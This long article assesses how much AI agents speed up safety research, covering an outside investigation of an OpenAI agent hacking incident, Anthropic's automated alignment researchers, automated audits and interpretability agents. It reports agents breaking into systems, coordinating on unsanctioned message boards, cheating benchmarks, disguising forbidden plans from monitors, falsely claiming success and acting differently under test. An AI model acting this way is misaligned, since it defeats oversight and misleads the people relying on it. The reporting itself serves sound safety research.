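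The investigators know that some of their trust in the analysis agents was misplaced. The agents made errors and poor judgement calls that the team did not notice for some time, and the team expects that others remain. GPT-5.6 Sol, which they used for the analysis, often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an analysis agent described a plainly malicious act without making clear that it was malicious. A second agent, asked to review the case, replied that the first might have overstated the problem. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had also made up about 5% of the agents in the incident, so the investigators were relying on a model that had taken part in it. They did not catch it lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

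Better prompts helped somewhat, but Wijk and colleagues believe a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors and written more useful reports. They also say that a similar investigation in the time they had would have been "completely infeasible" without AI.

Both statements can be true, but the speed-up can't be given as a number because a team without AI would have done different work. Three people would have read a few dozen transcripts carefully rather than spend thirty years reading them all. They would have asked narrower questions and probably missed the scale of what the agents did together. Reading everything was one of METR's "Cadillac tasks", worth attempting only with AI. AI plainly made the reading much faster, but nobody knows how much longer a human team would have taken to reach equally good conclusions, or how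 long the investigators would need to check the agents' work properly.

Some errors came from missing transcripts, not from poor reading. For a while the investigators thought that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared all over the message board, referred to a phase of a project. On their third visit, when they had nearly all of the transcripts, they learned that it was part of an agent's name.

Anthropic had a similar problem. After the Hugging Face attack, it reviewed 141,006 of its own test sessions and found that its models had broken into three organisations. But it had overlooked a set of sessions that contained the January attack. According to The Standard's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI model hacking incident during testing*, the company did not discover that attack until August. Reading the reviewed sessions faster would not have revealed it sooner, because its records were not among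 them.

### Four weeks from agreement to publication

The original plan was for two days on OpenAI's premises, but the work took four weeks from the agreement to the published report. The investigators' chronology shows how that time was spent.

| Date in 2026 | Progress of the investigation |
|---|---|
| 29 July | METR and Redwood reach an agreement with OpenAI, and the team starts work that evening |
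| 30–31 July | The team works with about 80 transcripts. OpenAI adds about 200 more and, late on the last day, the full message-board data |
| 1–3 August | The team submits a draft, revises it after comments from OpenAI and asks for broader data |
| 5–6 August | Second visit, still with about 285 transcripts |
| 7 August | The team submits a much longer report, warning that most of the relevant activity is probably missing |
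| 12 August | OpenAI replies with comments and redactions, estimates that the transcripts cover about 30% of the activity, and offers a fuller set |
| 15–16 August | Third visit, with about 1,200 transcripts, partly overlapping with the earlier ones |
| 19–21 August | The team submits a new version, OpenAI comments and redacts, and the team returns the revised text |
| 26 August | The investigators and OpenAI publish separate reports |

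The team was on the premises for six of these 28 days. If AI had done all of the on-site analysis instantly, the process would still have taken 22 days, making it only about 1.3 times faster, which is the limit given by the speed-up formula. Those 22 days included writing and editing, which AI can help with, but five of them passed between submitting the second report and hearing back from OpenAI, and another five between returning the final text and publication.

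The largest delay came from incomplete data. OpenAI had picked the early transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, whereas the later set contained every transcript that matched a simple search for activity on the message board. To check that this set was nearly complete, analysis agents took 100 random messages and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They found the exact action for 93 and the probable author of six more. The team did most of the analysis in the published report, and made all of its graphs, in the last two days on site. If the team had received the full set on the first day, it might have finished two weeks earlier. But OpenAI had said in early August that assembling everything the team wanted would take much more time.

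So technical research also depends on outsiders gaining access to an institution and on its staff answering candidly. Wijk and colleagues interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and relied on them to explain how the datasets had come about. It helped that a single company held the records and was under public pressure. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that critics in the industry were already demanding details, within two weeks of the attack, and that OpenAI had promised a technical report. Researchers who want to study how a hundred firms make decisions have to win the firms' trust without that pressure.

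### Who set the terms

The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, how they worked together, and whether the benchmark contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI had asked for the last question. It also set the period as 26 June to 13 July, although agents had been using unsanctioned message boards since May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. The agreement excluded the wider pattern of misbehaviour, its origins in training and the quality of OpenAI's response.

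OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. The private version of the report contained more than a hundred verbatim snippets of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed the team to publish thirty, so the team paraphrased others. METR took no payment. According to the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the redactions noted in the text.

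Critics argued in online discussions that nobody in another industry would call this an independent investigation. OpenAI chose the questions, could cut the text, and could refuse to invite the same people back, while getting good publicity for calling in outsiders. One critic wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air crashes, and said that legislators should compel companies to provide it if they would not offer it. Others thought the team was too small and the scope far too narrow for an incident of this size. A milder commenter pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back when the data proved inadequate.

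Wijk and colleagues concede part of this in a footnote. They write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from bringing in outsiders, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions. They think OpenAI was forthcoming and set an excellent precedent by bringing in researchers while its own inquiry was still under way.

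The criticism seems most serious for the questions the team was not allowed to ask. There is less sign of a whitewash in its work on the agreed questions. The team told OpenAI that the data were incomplete, got most of what was missing, and published findings more disturbing than the early accounts of the attack. But the report does not explain how the agents came to behave this way or show whether OpenAI's remedies will work, which are the most important questions for preventing another attack.

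### How long a full investigation would take

METR had made a more ambitious proposal the day before it signed the agreement. According to The Decoder's summary, it wanted companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with outside researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. METR had already documented 44 cases across the major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. A full investigation would examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's fixes addressed the cause. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally, they would also remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changed.

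METR estimates that a full investigation of an incident could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. AI agents can search training data and write the code for experiments. However, the time needed to retrain a model depends on the available computers, and the developer has to agree to provide computing power and let outsiders see some of its most closely guarded information.

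Anthropic has since offered broader access for the four break-ins by its own models. On 9 September it announced that it had engaged METR for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. METR may examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with it. But outside investigators can start only once somebody discloses an incident. The same article mentions that OpenAI had kept quiet about another episode, in which its agents hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, until Reuters reported it.

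The terms of external reviews still vary, even at one company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic shared extensive private data. It could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that it had done so and whether any findings depended on the missing information. METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but disagreed with the company in thinking it plausible that the models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

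Neither review investigated an incident. METR's publications list, *Updates*, included no report on the Anthropic break-ins as of 23 November, almost eleven weeks after the company announced the investigation.

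## Evaluations and fixes for measurable failures

The investigators at OpenAI waited more than two weeks for a nearly complete set of records, and they could not rerun the model they were studying. By contrast, a researcher who wants to make a small open-weight model less deceptive can download it, train it for half an hour and score it on a set of test questions, without asking anyone's permission. Carlsmith calls this "number-go-up" research, and if AI agents can do any safety research largely by themselves, this is the kind they should be able to do.

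The best evidence that AI assistants can fix measurable failures comes from an experiment that Anthropic first published in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents that propose, run and revise experiments meant to make another model behave better. The agents worked on ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), revealing private information, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. They tried to improve open-weight models with two to seven billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models.

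### From literature survey to leaderboard

For each failure, the experiment went through the same steps.

1. Four agents searched the literature and wrote a shared survey, with a recipe for reproducing each method they found.
2. Five researcher agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, started work in parallel. Their briefing described the failure, named three to five benchmarks for it and gave the target model's current score on each. It contained no test questions.
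3. Each agent chose a method and described it in a short paper, with its reasoning and training recipe but no results. The system froze this text before training, so the agent could not later adjust its explanation to fit the outcome.
4. A monitoring agent read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. Another monitor checked that the code matched the paper.
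5. The agent's program trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a data-centre chip.
6. A separate evaluator scored the trained model on questions the agents could not see, and posted the result to a forum and leaderboard that all five agents read.
7. Each agent then chose its next method, and carried on for up to 48 hours or until its scores stopped improving.

In the work on deception, for example, the target model could answer simple factual questions, but often answered falsely if the user offered a tip for saying what they wanted to hear or had already written something false. The winning method trained the model to give its ordinary answer regardless. It also used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a statement in them was true, so the model learned to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything. The best human idea for this failure used the same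 basic mechanism.

### How the score works

For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score a method had covered:

share of gap closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. With three benchmarks, this means multiplying the three shares and taking the cube root. The figures below are invented to show the calculation.

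| Benchmark | Score before | Score after | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.50 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 / 0.80 = 0.125 |

The product is 0.05 and its cube root is 0.37, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.475. If benchmark C had stayed at 0.20, its share would be zero and the overall score would be too, however well the method did on A and B.

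This rule keeps agents from specialising in one test. When Chen and colleagues instead scored a team on a single benchmark for hidden instructions, its winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two related benchmarks the team had not worked on, the same method closed 2.0% of one gap and widened the other by 11.9%. In a similar test on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, some methods scored well by making the model refuse nearly everything. One resulting model complied with only 6% of harmless requests. An additional check, which someone had to think of adding, rejected these methods.

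### The agents and the 28 researchers

The agents raised the score on all ten failures, closing 26% to 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. For every failure, the model trained with the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not been told about. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had reported in March that another agent could reduce sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks with minimal human help.

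For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each method. Chen and colleagues turned these methods into code and scored them the same way. On all seven failures, the agents overtook the best human method, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. Five agents working for the full 6.4 hours would cost about $130, compared with up to $1,200 for one human method. Neither figure includes the cost of the chips.

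The comparison was uneven, and Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct one. The human researchers never saw a result, so they could not fix an idea that nearly worked. The agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy measurements, so it probably owes something to luck. The geometric mean also puts a single attempt at a disadvantage, because an idea scores zero if it leaves just one benchmark unimproved. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours to outscore the humans.

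Anthropic's figures for deception exaggerate the agents' advantage over the researchers. The agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%, but the agents' figure averages the best methods from several runs, while the researchers' figure averages all the ideas of six people. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human one. If so, the best human idea closed roughly 60% to 70% of the gap, even though its inventor ran no experiments.

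None of this measures a speed-up in the sense used here, because nobody timed people reaching the same score. An experiment that Anthropic announced in April in *Automated Alignment Researchers* comes a little closer to doing so. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, as a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than themselves. Two of the paper's authors spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the performance lost by using the weaker labels. Nine agents recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000. People and agents again reached very different levels of quality, so the ratio of their times would be a poor measure of speed-up.

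The speed-up is probably still large. If a person takes half a day to write and debug one training program, 150 programs would take 75 working days, and the agents needed two days at most. But a good researcher would try far fewer methods and might not lose much. Chen and colleagues separately audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard, scoring deception from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. One of the weakest methods scored 8.1, a mid-ranked one 5.4 and the winner 5.7. The second half of the search may have improved the benchmark scores more than it improved the model, but the audit covered only four methods for each of two failures, which is too few to show that this half was wasted.

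How much the agents gain from human direction is also unclear. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own, and found similar results. In the April experiment, however, agents that each started with a different rough direction improved much faster than agents given no direction, which soon converged on a few approaches.

### Side effects and cheating

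Anthropic's summary says that the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities, which is too strong. The target models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, and in five of them the score fell by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. These methods passed because the check used only 200 questions and could not reliably detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and its abstract described the methods as "preserving" general capability. The later version drops "Reliably" from the title and adds "Well-characterized", and its abstract says "largely preserving".

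Chen and colleagues also found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), which they excluded. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten it wrote training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some attempts involved more than one of these. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard. The monitor that caught them relied heavily on agents admitting to cheating in their written reasoning, and Anthropic warns that this might not work with future models.

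A method that works on small models may not work on the models people use. Wen and colleagues tried one of the best methods from April on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training systems, and it made no measurable difference. They suspect they applied it badly.

Chen and colleagues did better by having the agent work directly on a large model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, before most of that model's alignment training. It closed 65% of the gap, close to the released model's 72%. But the agent was optimising its score on the same audit that produced these figures, and the audit covered only the ten failures. Chen and colleagues caution that the result does not apply to the model's alignment as a whole.

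### Automated audits

AI agents carried out the audit in these experiments. To test for a new kind of misbehaviour by hand, a researcher has to build a simulated environment, run the model in it many times and read the transcripts. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) automates most of this. The researcher writes a short instruction describing a situation, such as one in which an AI financial adviser reads in a file that tomorrow's update will make it favour risky investments. An auditor model then plays the user, invents the files and tools, and talks to the model under test. If the conversation is unproductive, the auditor can rewind it and try something else. A judge model picks out the important passages and scores the transcript on 36 qualities, such as deceiving the user, and the researcher reads the transcripts that look most interesting.

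In one example from Anthropic, researchers spent more than an afternoon building a test of whether models depend on their written reasoning, then rebuilt it a few months later with Petri in about 15 minutes. If the afternoon lasted four hours, the rebuild was 16 times as fast. The speed-up for a new investigation would be smaller, because the researchers already knew what they wanted when they rebuilt the test, and the figure covers only building it.

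People still choose which behaviours to look for. In October 2025, Anthropic wrote that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios and worked best when a person supplied the details. Agents have since taken over some of that work. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that needs a person only to describe the behaviour. It then generates scenarios and measures how often and how severely the behaviour occurs. Chen and colleagues likewise told their auditor to make up a new scenario each time for a behaviour that a person had named.

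People also have to work out what a finding means. In Petri's tests, some models reported their fictional employers to outsiders for wrongdoing. Anthropic's researchers suspected that the models were partly following the conventions of a story, so they wrote versions in which the company had done nothing wrong. In one version, the company was dumping clean water into the ocean and wanted to keep it secret. The models still sometimes reported the company, though less often. Someone who had only counted the reports would have thought the models were more principled than they were.

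Several teams have checked how far automated audits can be trusted:

- Anthropic's researchers trained models to have hidden bad habits and then sent agents to look for them, in what VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* describes as auditing games. One agent found seven of ten implanted behaviours, according to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. Another agent built evaluations, and 88% of them measured what they were supposed to.
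- Gupta and colleagues report that Bloom's scores correlate strongly with their own hand-labelled judgements.
- Song and Qi (2026), in *ANCHOR*, generated test tasks from US court records, reviewed 30 of them by hand and found that 26 faithfully kept the illegal intent of the original.
- When Anthropic had the same judge score the same Petri transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically correlated at between 0.75 and 0.85. GPT-5 appeared to judge OpenAI's models more leniently than other judges did.

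These are good results for a first screening, but they come from cases where somebody already had the answer or could easily check it. Nobody knows what fraction of a commercial model's unknown failures an auditor would find. A model may also behave better if it detects that it is being tested. Some of Petri's simulated messages had 2024 dates, which a newer model could identify as out of date. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added countermeasures and 70 new scenarios. Anthropic recommends that researchers read a sample of transcripts themselves, though it said when it later donated Petri that it had used the tool in assessing every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

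### Deciding what to measure

People did a good deal of work before the 48 hours began. Chen and colleagues selected three to five benchmarks for each failure, plus one to keep hidden, for a total of 40 to 60. For each candidate benchmark, they checked about 25 questions and 25 answers by hand to confirm that the marking was correct and that the questions elicited the behaviour. That comes to 2,000 to 3,000 items, not counting those from benchmarks they rejected.

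Other researchers had built most of these benchmarks over several years. MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise states as true, has 16 authors. The material for one racial bias test goes back to a 2004 field experiment on hiring discrimination by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan. So even this very technical research depended partly on studies of how people behave.

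Wen and colleagues think that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from inventing and testing methods to designing evaluations. They tried hard to make their own tests difficult to cheat, but the agents still cheated in ways that no one on the team had predicted. On mathematics problems, the agents found that the most common answer was usually right. They also worked out some hidden answers by changing one guess at a time and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues ended up using only one of their three datasets for the main search.

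Agents may also be able to do part of this design work. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three experiments at the research organisation Arcadia Impact. In the run it reports as most successful, agents had to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive further training. The intended measure turned out to be useless. The agents reached the maximum score almost immediately, so they devised harder tests for themselves and went on to solve the problem. They did much the same when the researchers repeated the run. The goal of this task was clear even though the measure was bad. In another run, about whether AI safety researchers are absorbing Claude's opinions, the agents mostly resubmitted identical drafts in the hope of a better mark from an AI judge.

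That question is much closer to research on slow threats. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that when people struggle to supervise the work, its results could look compelling but contain serious errors that nobody notices. Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly to avoid this danger. They also note that some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, which leaves the agents nothing to improve. Others may appear only after an AI has been working for days, so an agent could run far fewer experiments. Chen and colleagues expect fixes for such failures to come more slowly than gains in capability.

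The more often researchers can reuse a benchmark, the less its design work limits the overall speed-up. Suppose, as an invented example, that building a benchmark takes 40 weeks, and that a fix takes ten weeks by hand or one week with agents. If researchers use the benchmark for only one fix, agents shorten the project from 50 weeks to 41, a speed-up of only 1.2. If they use it for ten fixes, agents shorten the project from 140 weeks to 50, a speed-up of 2.8. Benchmarks do become less useful as models improve, but a team can run an existing one on a new model in about half an hour, whereas a researcher who has designed a good measure of human influence over company decisions still has to go back to the companies for each new measurement.

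## Interpretability and open-ended safety research

The agents in Anthropic's experiment always had a benchmark score to raise, but much technical safety research has no such score. Interpretability researchers, for example, try to find out which computations inside a model produce its behaviour, and experts can disagree about whether they have succeeded.

A language model turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic. Researchers can read all the numbers, but few of them mean anything on their own. So researchers look for features, which are patterns of activity that respond to one kind of content, such as French text, and for circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a task together. They label the features, test an explanation by changing something inside the model, and judge whether it is good enough. AI has greatly reduced the work of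 labelling, but so far it is much less reliable at testing and judging explanations.

### Labelling features

Automated labelling began in 2023, when Bills and colleagues had one language model describe what makes a neuron active and another predict the neuron's activity from that description. Researchers still use this approach, according to *ADAG* (2026).

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) automated a later stage. An attribution graph is a map of the features that contributed to one prediction. To interpret one, researchers have to sort dozens or hundreds of features into named groups, which can take one to two hours. Patel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini describe and sort the features, for about 5 cents on a small graph and 60 cents on a large one. They tested the method on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", where the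 model under study first has to recall Texas. It found a group of features for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 cases.

AI assistants save the most time when there are many graphs to label. Patel and colleagues used a model to label 1,000 small graphs made from Wikipedia sentences for perhaps $50, a task that would have taken a person 25 to 50 working weeks. Another model picked ten for the researchers to read, and they found two interesting. In one, features related to rivers were active while the model under study completed a sentence about a highway that follows "the North" with the word "Fork". The sentence had not mentioned water, so the model may already have been preparing to name a river.

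Patel and colleagues compared the quality of the automated and human groups on 15 graphs that people had labelled by hand. An AI judge read a group's description and had to pick which of ten features belonged to that group. It succeeded about 81% of the time with the automated groups and 67% with the human ones. The test probably favoured the automated groups, because the judge chose between written descriptions of features, and GPT-5 mini had used the same kind of description to sort the features. When the judge instead had to pick out the texts that activate a feature, it succeeded about 82% of the time with both kinds of group. On arithmetic, the automated labels were too coarse to capture structure researchers already knew about.

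A label based on a handful of examples can also be wrong. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that tests its own labels. The agent writes 12 passages that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, runs them through the model, and revises the label. One feature was first labeled as relating to technology and troubleshooting, but the tests showed that it responded to informal French. Depending on the model behind the agent, a revised label ranked first for 64% to 83% of features. This is weak evidence that revision improves labels, because the original competed against as many as four revisions, and if all five labels were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance.

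### Testing an explanation

Even an accurate label does not show that the model uses the feature. To test whether it does, researchers intervene on the model, for example by switching off a component or replacing its output with the output from a different prompt, and check whether the answer changes as they expected.

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 84 small circuits. Other researchers had built the circuits from short programs, so the correct explanations were available. The agent examines a component, proposes an explanation of what the component does, and designs and runs an intervention to test it. If the result contradicts the explanation, the agent tries again, up to three times. Khan and colleagues also tried the method on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B,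 an ordinary language model.

| Model behind the agent | Quality of test plans (0 to 2) | Code runs without errors | Tasks described correctly (84 circuits) | Components explained correctly (Llama, out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.71 | 52% | 63% | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.24 | 93% | 75% | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.41 | 80% | 83% | 1 |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 0.71 | 62% | 25% | Not tested |

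The agents based on commercial models almost always had a sensible hypothesis. Human raters scored how well the hypotheses followed from the observations at an average of 1.94 out of 2. Most failures came during testing. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code runs failed, often because of ordinary programming mistakes. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes.

It may be harder to stop agents from skipping the test. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, without prescribing a procedure. It intervened on the model in only 15 cases. In 12 others it relied on observation alone, and in the remaining four it guessed the task from examples without loading the model. It still described the tasks correctly about 77% of the time, as often as the agent that followed the procedure. Someone who graded only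 the final answers would not have noticed that about half of them lacked causal evidence.

### What counts as an explanation

Agents' explanations of ordinary language models usually have to be compared with those of human experts, who may be wrong themselves. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 six circuits already explained in published papers. The agent designed its own experiments, using about 14 tool calls per component, and its explanations seemed competitive with the published ones.

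Agreement with published papers was a poor way to tell a careful investigation from an informed guess. One of the papers described a component as attending to the previous word or word fragment, but when Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages, the component attended most to that position in only 42% of them. An agent that disagreed with the paper might therefore have been right. Claude could also recite at least one of the circuits from memory, down to the individual components, although it did not mention this during the analysis. Its accuracy fell when Haklay and colleagues heavily scrambled the experimental results, so it was not relying on memory alone. But a simpler system, in which Claude was given one batch of results to explain, did about as well as the agent.

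Haklay and colleagues propose a way to check, without an expert, how well an agent has grouped a model's components. If two components do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output, so a program can score a grouping by measuring that change. On four of the five tasks they tested, higher-scoring groupings also tended to agree more with the experts' groupings. The check covers only part of an explanation, because a grouping can be right even when the description of what the group does is wrong.

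### Errors that nobody notices

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, published in May 2026 by four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, examines how such problems could affect safety decisions. Before relying on a new model, a developer needs an estimate of how likely the model is to be scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). The paper argues that this estimate could be badly wrong even if the agents that help produce it are not scheming themselves.

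Researchers cannot safely test whether a powerful model would cause a disaster by giving it the chance. They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal about the model's behaviour in real use. They have no clear way to check that judgement, and it may be systematically wrong. If developers train agents to win human approval, the errors that remain will tend to be those that people overlook. Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested.

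Confidence can still rise, because agents can produce so much evidence. Suppose, hypothetically, that ten studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if they share an assumption about how models behave that has a 5% chance of being false, and its being false would make them all wrong, that chance is at least 5%. An eleventh study with the same assumption would make the case for safety look stronger, but the chance that all the studies are wrong would still be at least 5%.

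In other sciences, later experiments usually expose such errors, although this can take decades. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed in the ether, a supposed medium for light waves, until experiments and Einstein's theory led them to abandon it. The paper warns that a developer might release a dangerous model before anyone discovers the mistake.

The paper has little direct evidence that safety research already contains errors of this kind. It cites tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time. But it acknowledges that people can still easily catch many such errors. The undetected mistakes made by analysis agents at OpenAI are a closer example.

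Carlsmith had suggested a way forward a year earlier, in his essay grading research by how people can check it. He argues that agents could first do a huge amount of empirical alignment research, including work on better ways to check conceptual research. For example, they could study how a model trained on one kind of task behaves on another, or test methods for detecting scheming. He also points out that people can judge the process behind research as well as the result. It helps to know that a colleague was honestly trying to get the right answer, and better tools might provide similar evidence about an AI.

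The two positions are more similar than they appear. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* recommends similar experiments, such as giving non-experts a problem that experts can solve and measuring which supervision methods help the non-experts judge an agent's answer. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether a check that works when people know the answer will also work when they don't.

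The interpretability experiments offer a little evidence on both sides. The swap test supports Carlsmith, because it is a new check that came out of empirical work, and agents could presumably help develop more. But in Khan and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the best explanations of the artificial circuits and by far the worst of the one in Llama, where it often mistook a correlation for a cause. Choosing an agent by its explanations on the benchmark would therefore have meant choosing the wrong one. The Llama circuit had only ten components, though, and the other two commercial models did reasonably well on it.

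### Two unpublished research questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment with two unpublished papers mentioned earlier. Interpretability agents start with a circuit to explain, but these agents received only a research question. They could not look up the answer and had to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables of data receives data unlike any it has processed before. For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to rented chips.

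The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The papers were poor, and the original authors gave them 2 and 1 out of 6. The authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents abandoned these after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers found many of the faults the authors later criticised, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents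 needed to start again, but instead they added caveats and narrowed their claims. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same faults. That agent did find a realistic dataset, but it spent its whole budget in just over two days.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the manuscripts, and might have preferred their own approach. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, which they disclose as a possible bias. The original authors had also spent months on their papers, though Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped the agents, which did not use the time they had. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's Fable 5 model because Anthropic had deliberately limited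 its abilities in frontier AI research.

The experiment gives no figure for speed-up, because the agents never produced work of equal quality. But it suggests that p, the automatable share, is well above zero even in open-ended research. A researcher who chose the direction, rejected weak tests and left the engineering to agents could still save a lot of time. The agents also caught some of their own mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subordinate agent invented or misrepresented a result, and the lead agent caught all five before the final draft.

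### What the laboratories measure

AI developers describe much greater progress inside their own companies, but their figures are self-reported and cover AI research in general, so they are weak evidence about safety research.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of human labour. This figure counts how long the agents run, whether or not they achieve anything useful. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that it shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and OpenAI says people still choose its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

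In June, Anthropic published figures on its own research in *When AI builds itself*. It describes a benchmark in which a model has to reproduce a published study from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. At Anthropic, models now write code faster than people can review it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic recognises this as a case of Amdahl's law, under which the steps that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole process can get.

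According to a summary on gentic.news, the company has also tried to measure research judgement by comparing what its researchers did next in a working session with what a model would have done. The model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This is consistent with what Kirgis and colleagues found, because an agent can choose sensible next steps and still fail to notice that the project as a whole is not making progress. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that the company's Mythos Preview model raised their output about fourfold. METR's 2025 trial is a reason to treat such estimates with caution.

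### A researcher changes his estimate twice

One interpretability researcher used to expect AI to make safety research two or three times faster at most, because he thinks the field is mainly short of good ideas. A tenfold speed-up seemed to need AI capable enough to be dangerous. He revised his expectations after noticing how much of his team's time went into trying ideas out. The team works on parameter decomposition, which breaks a network's weights into simpler parts, and it had to compare more than 20 ways of training the method, each with many possible settings. Moderately capable agents could do much of this. He estimated that even if models stopped improving, 6 to 12 months of improvements to tools could make the project three to five times as fast as it had been a year earlier.

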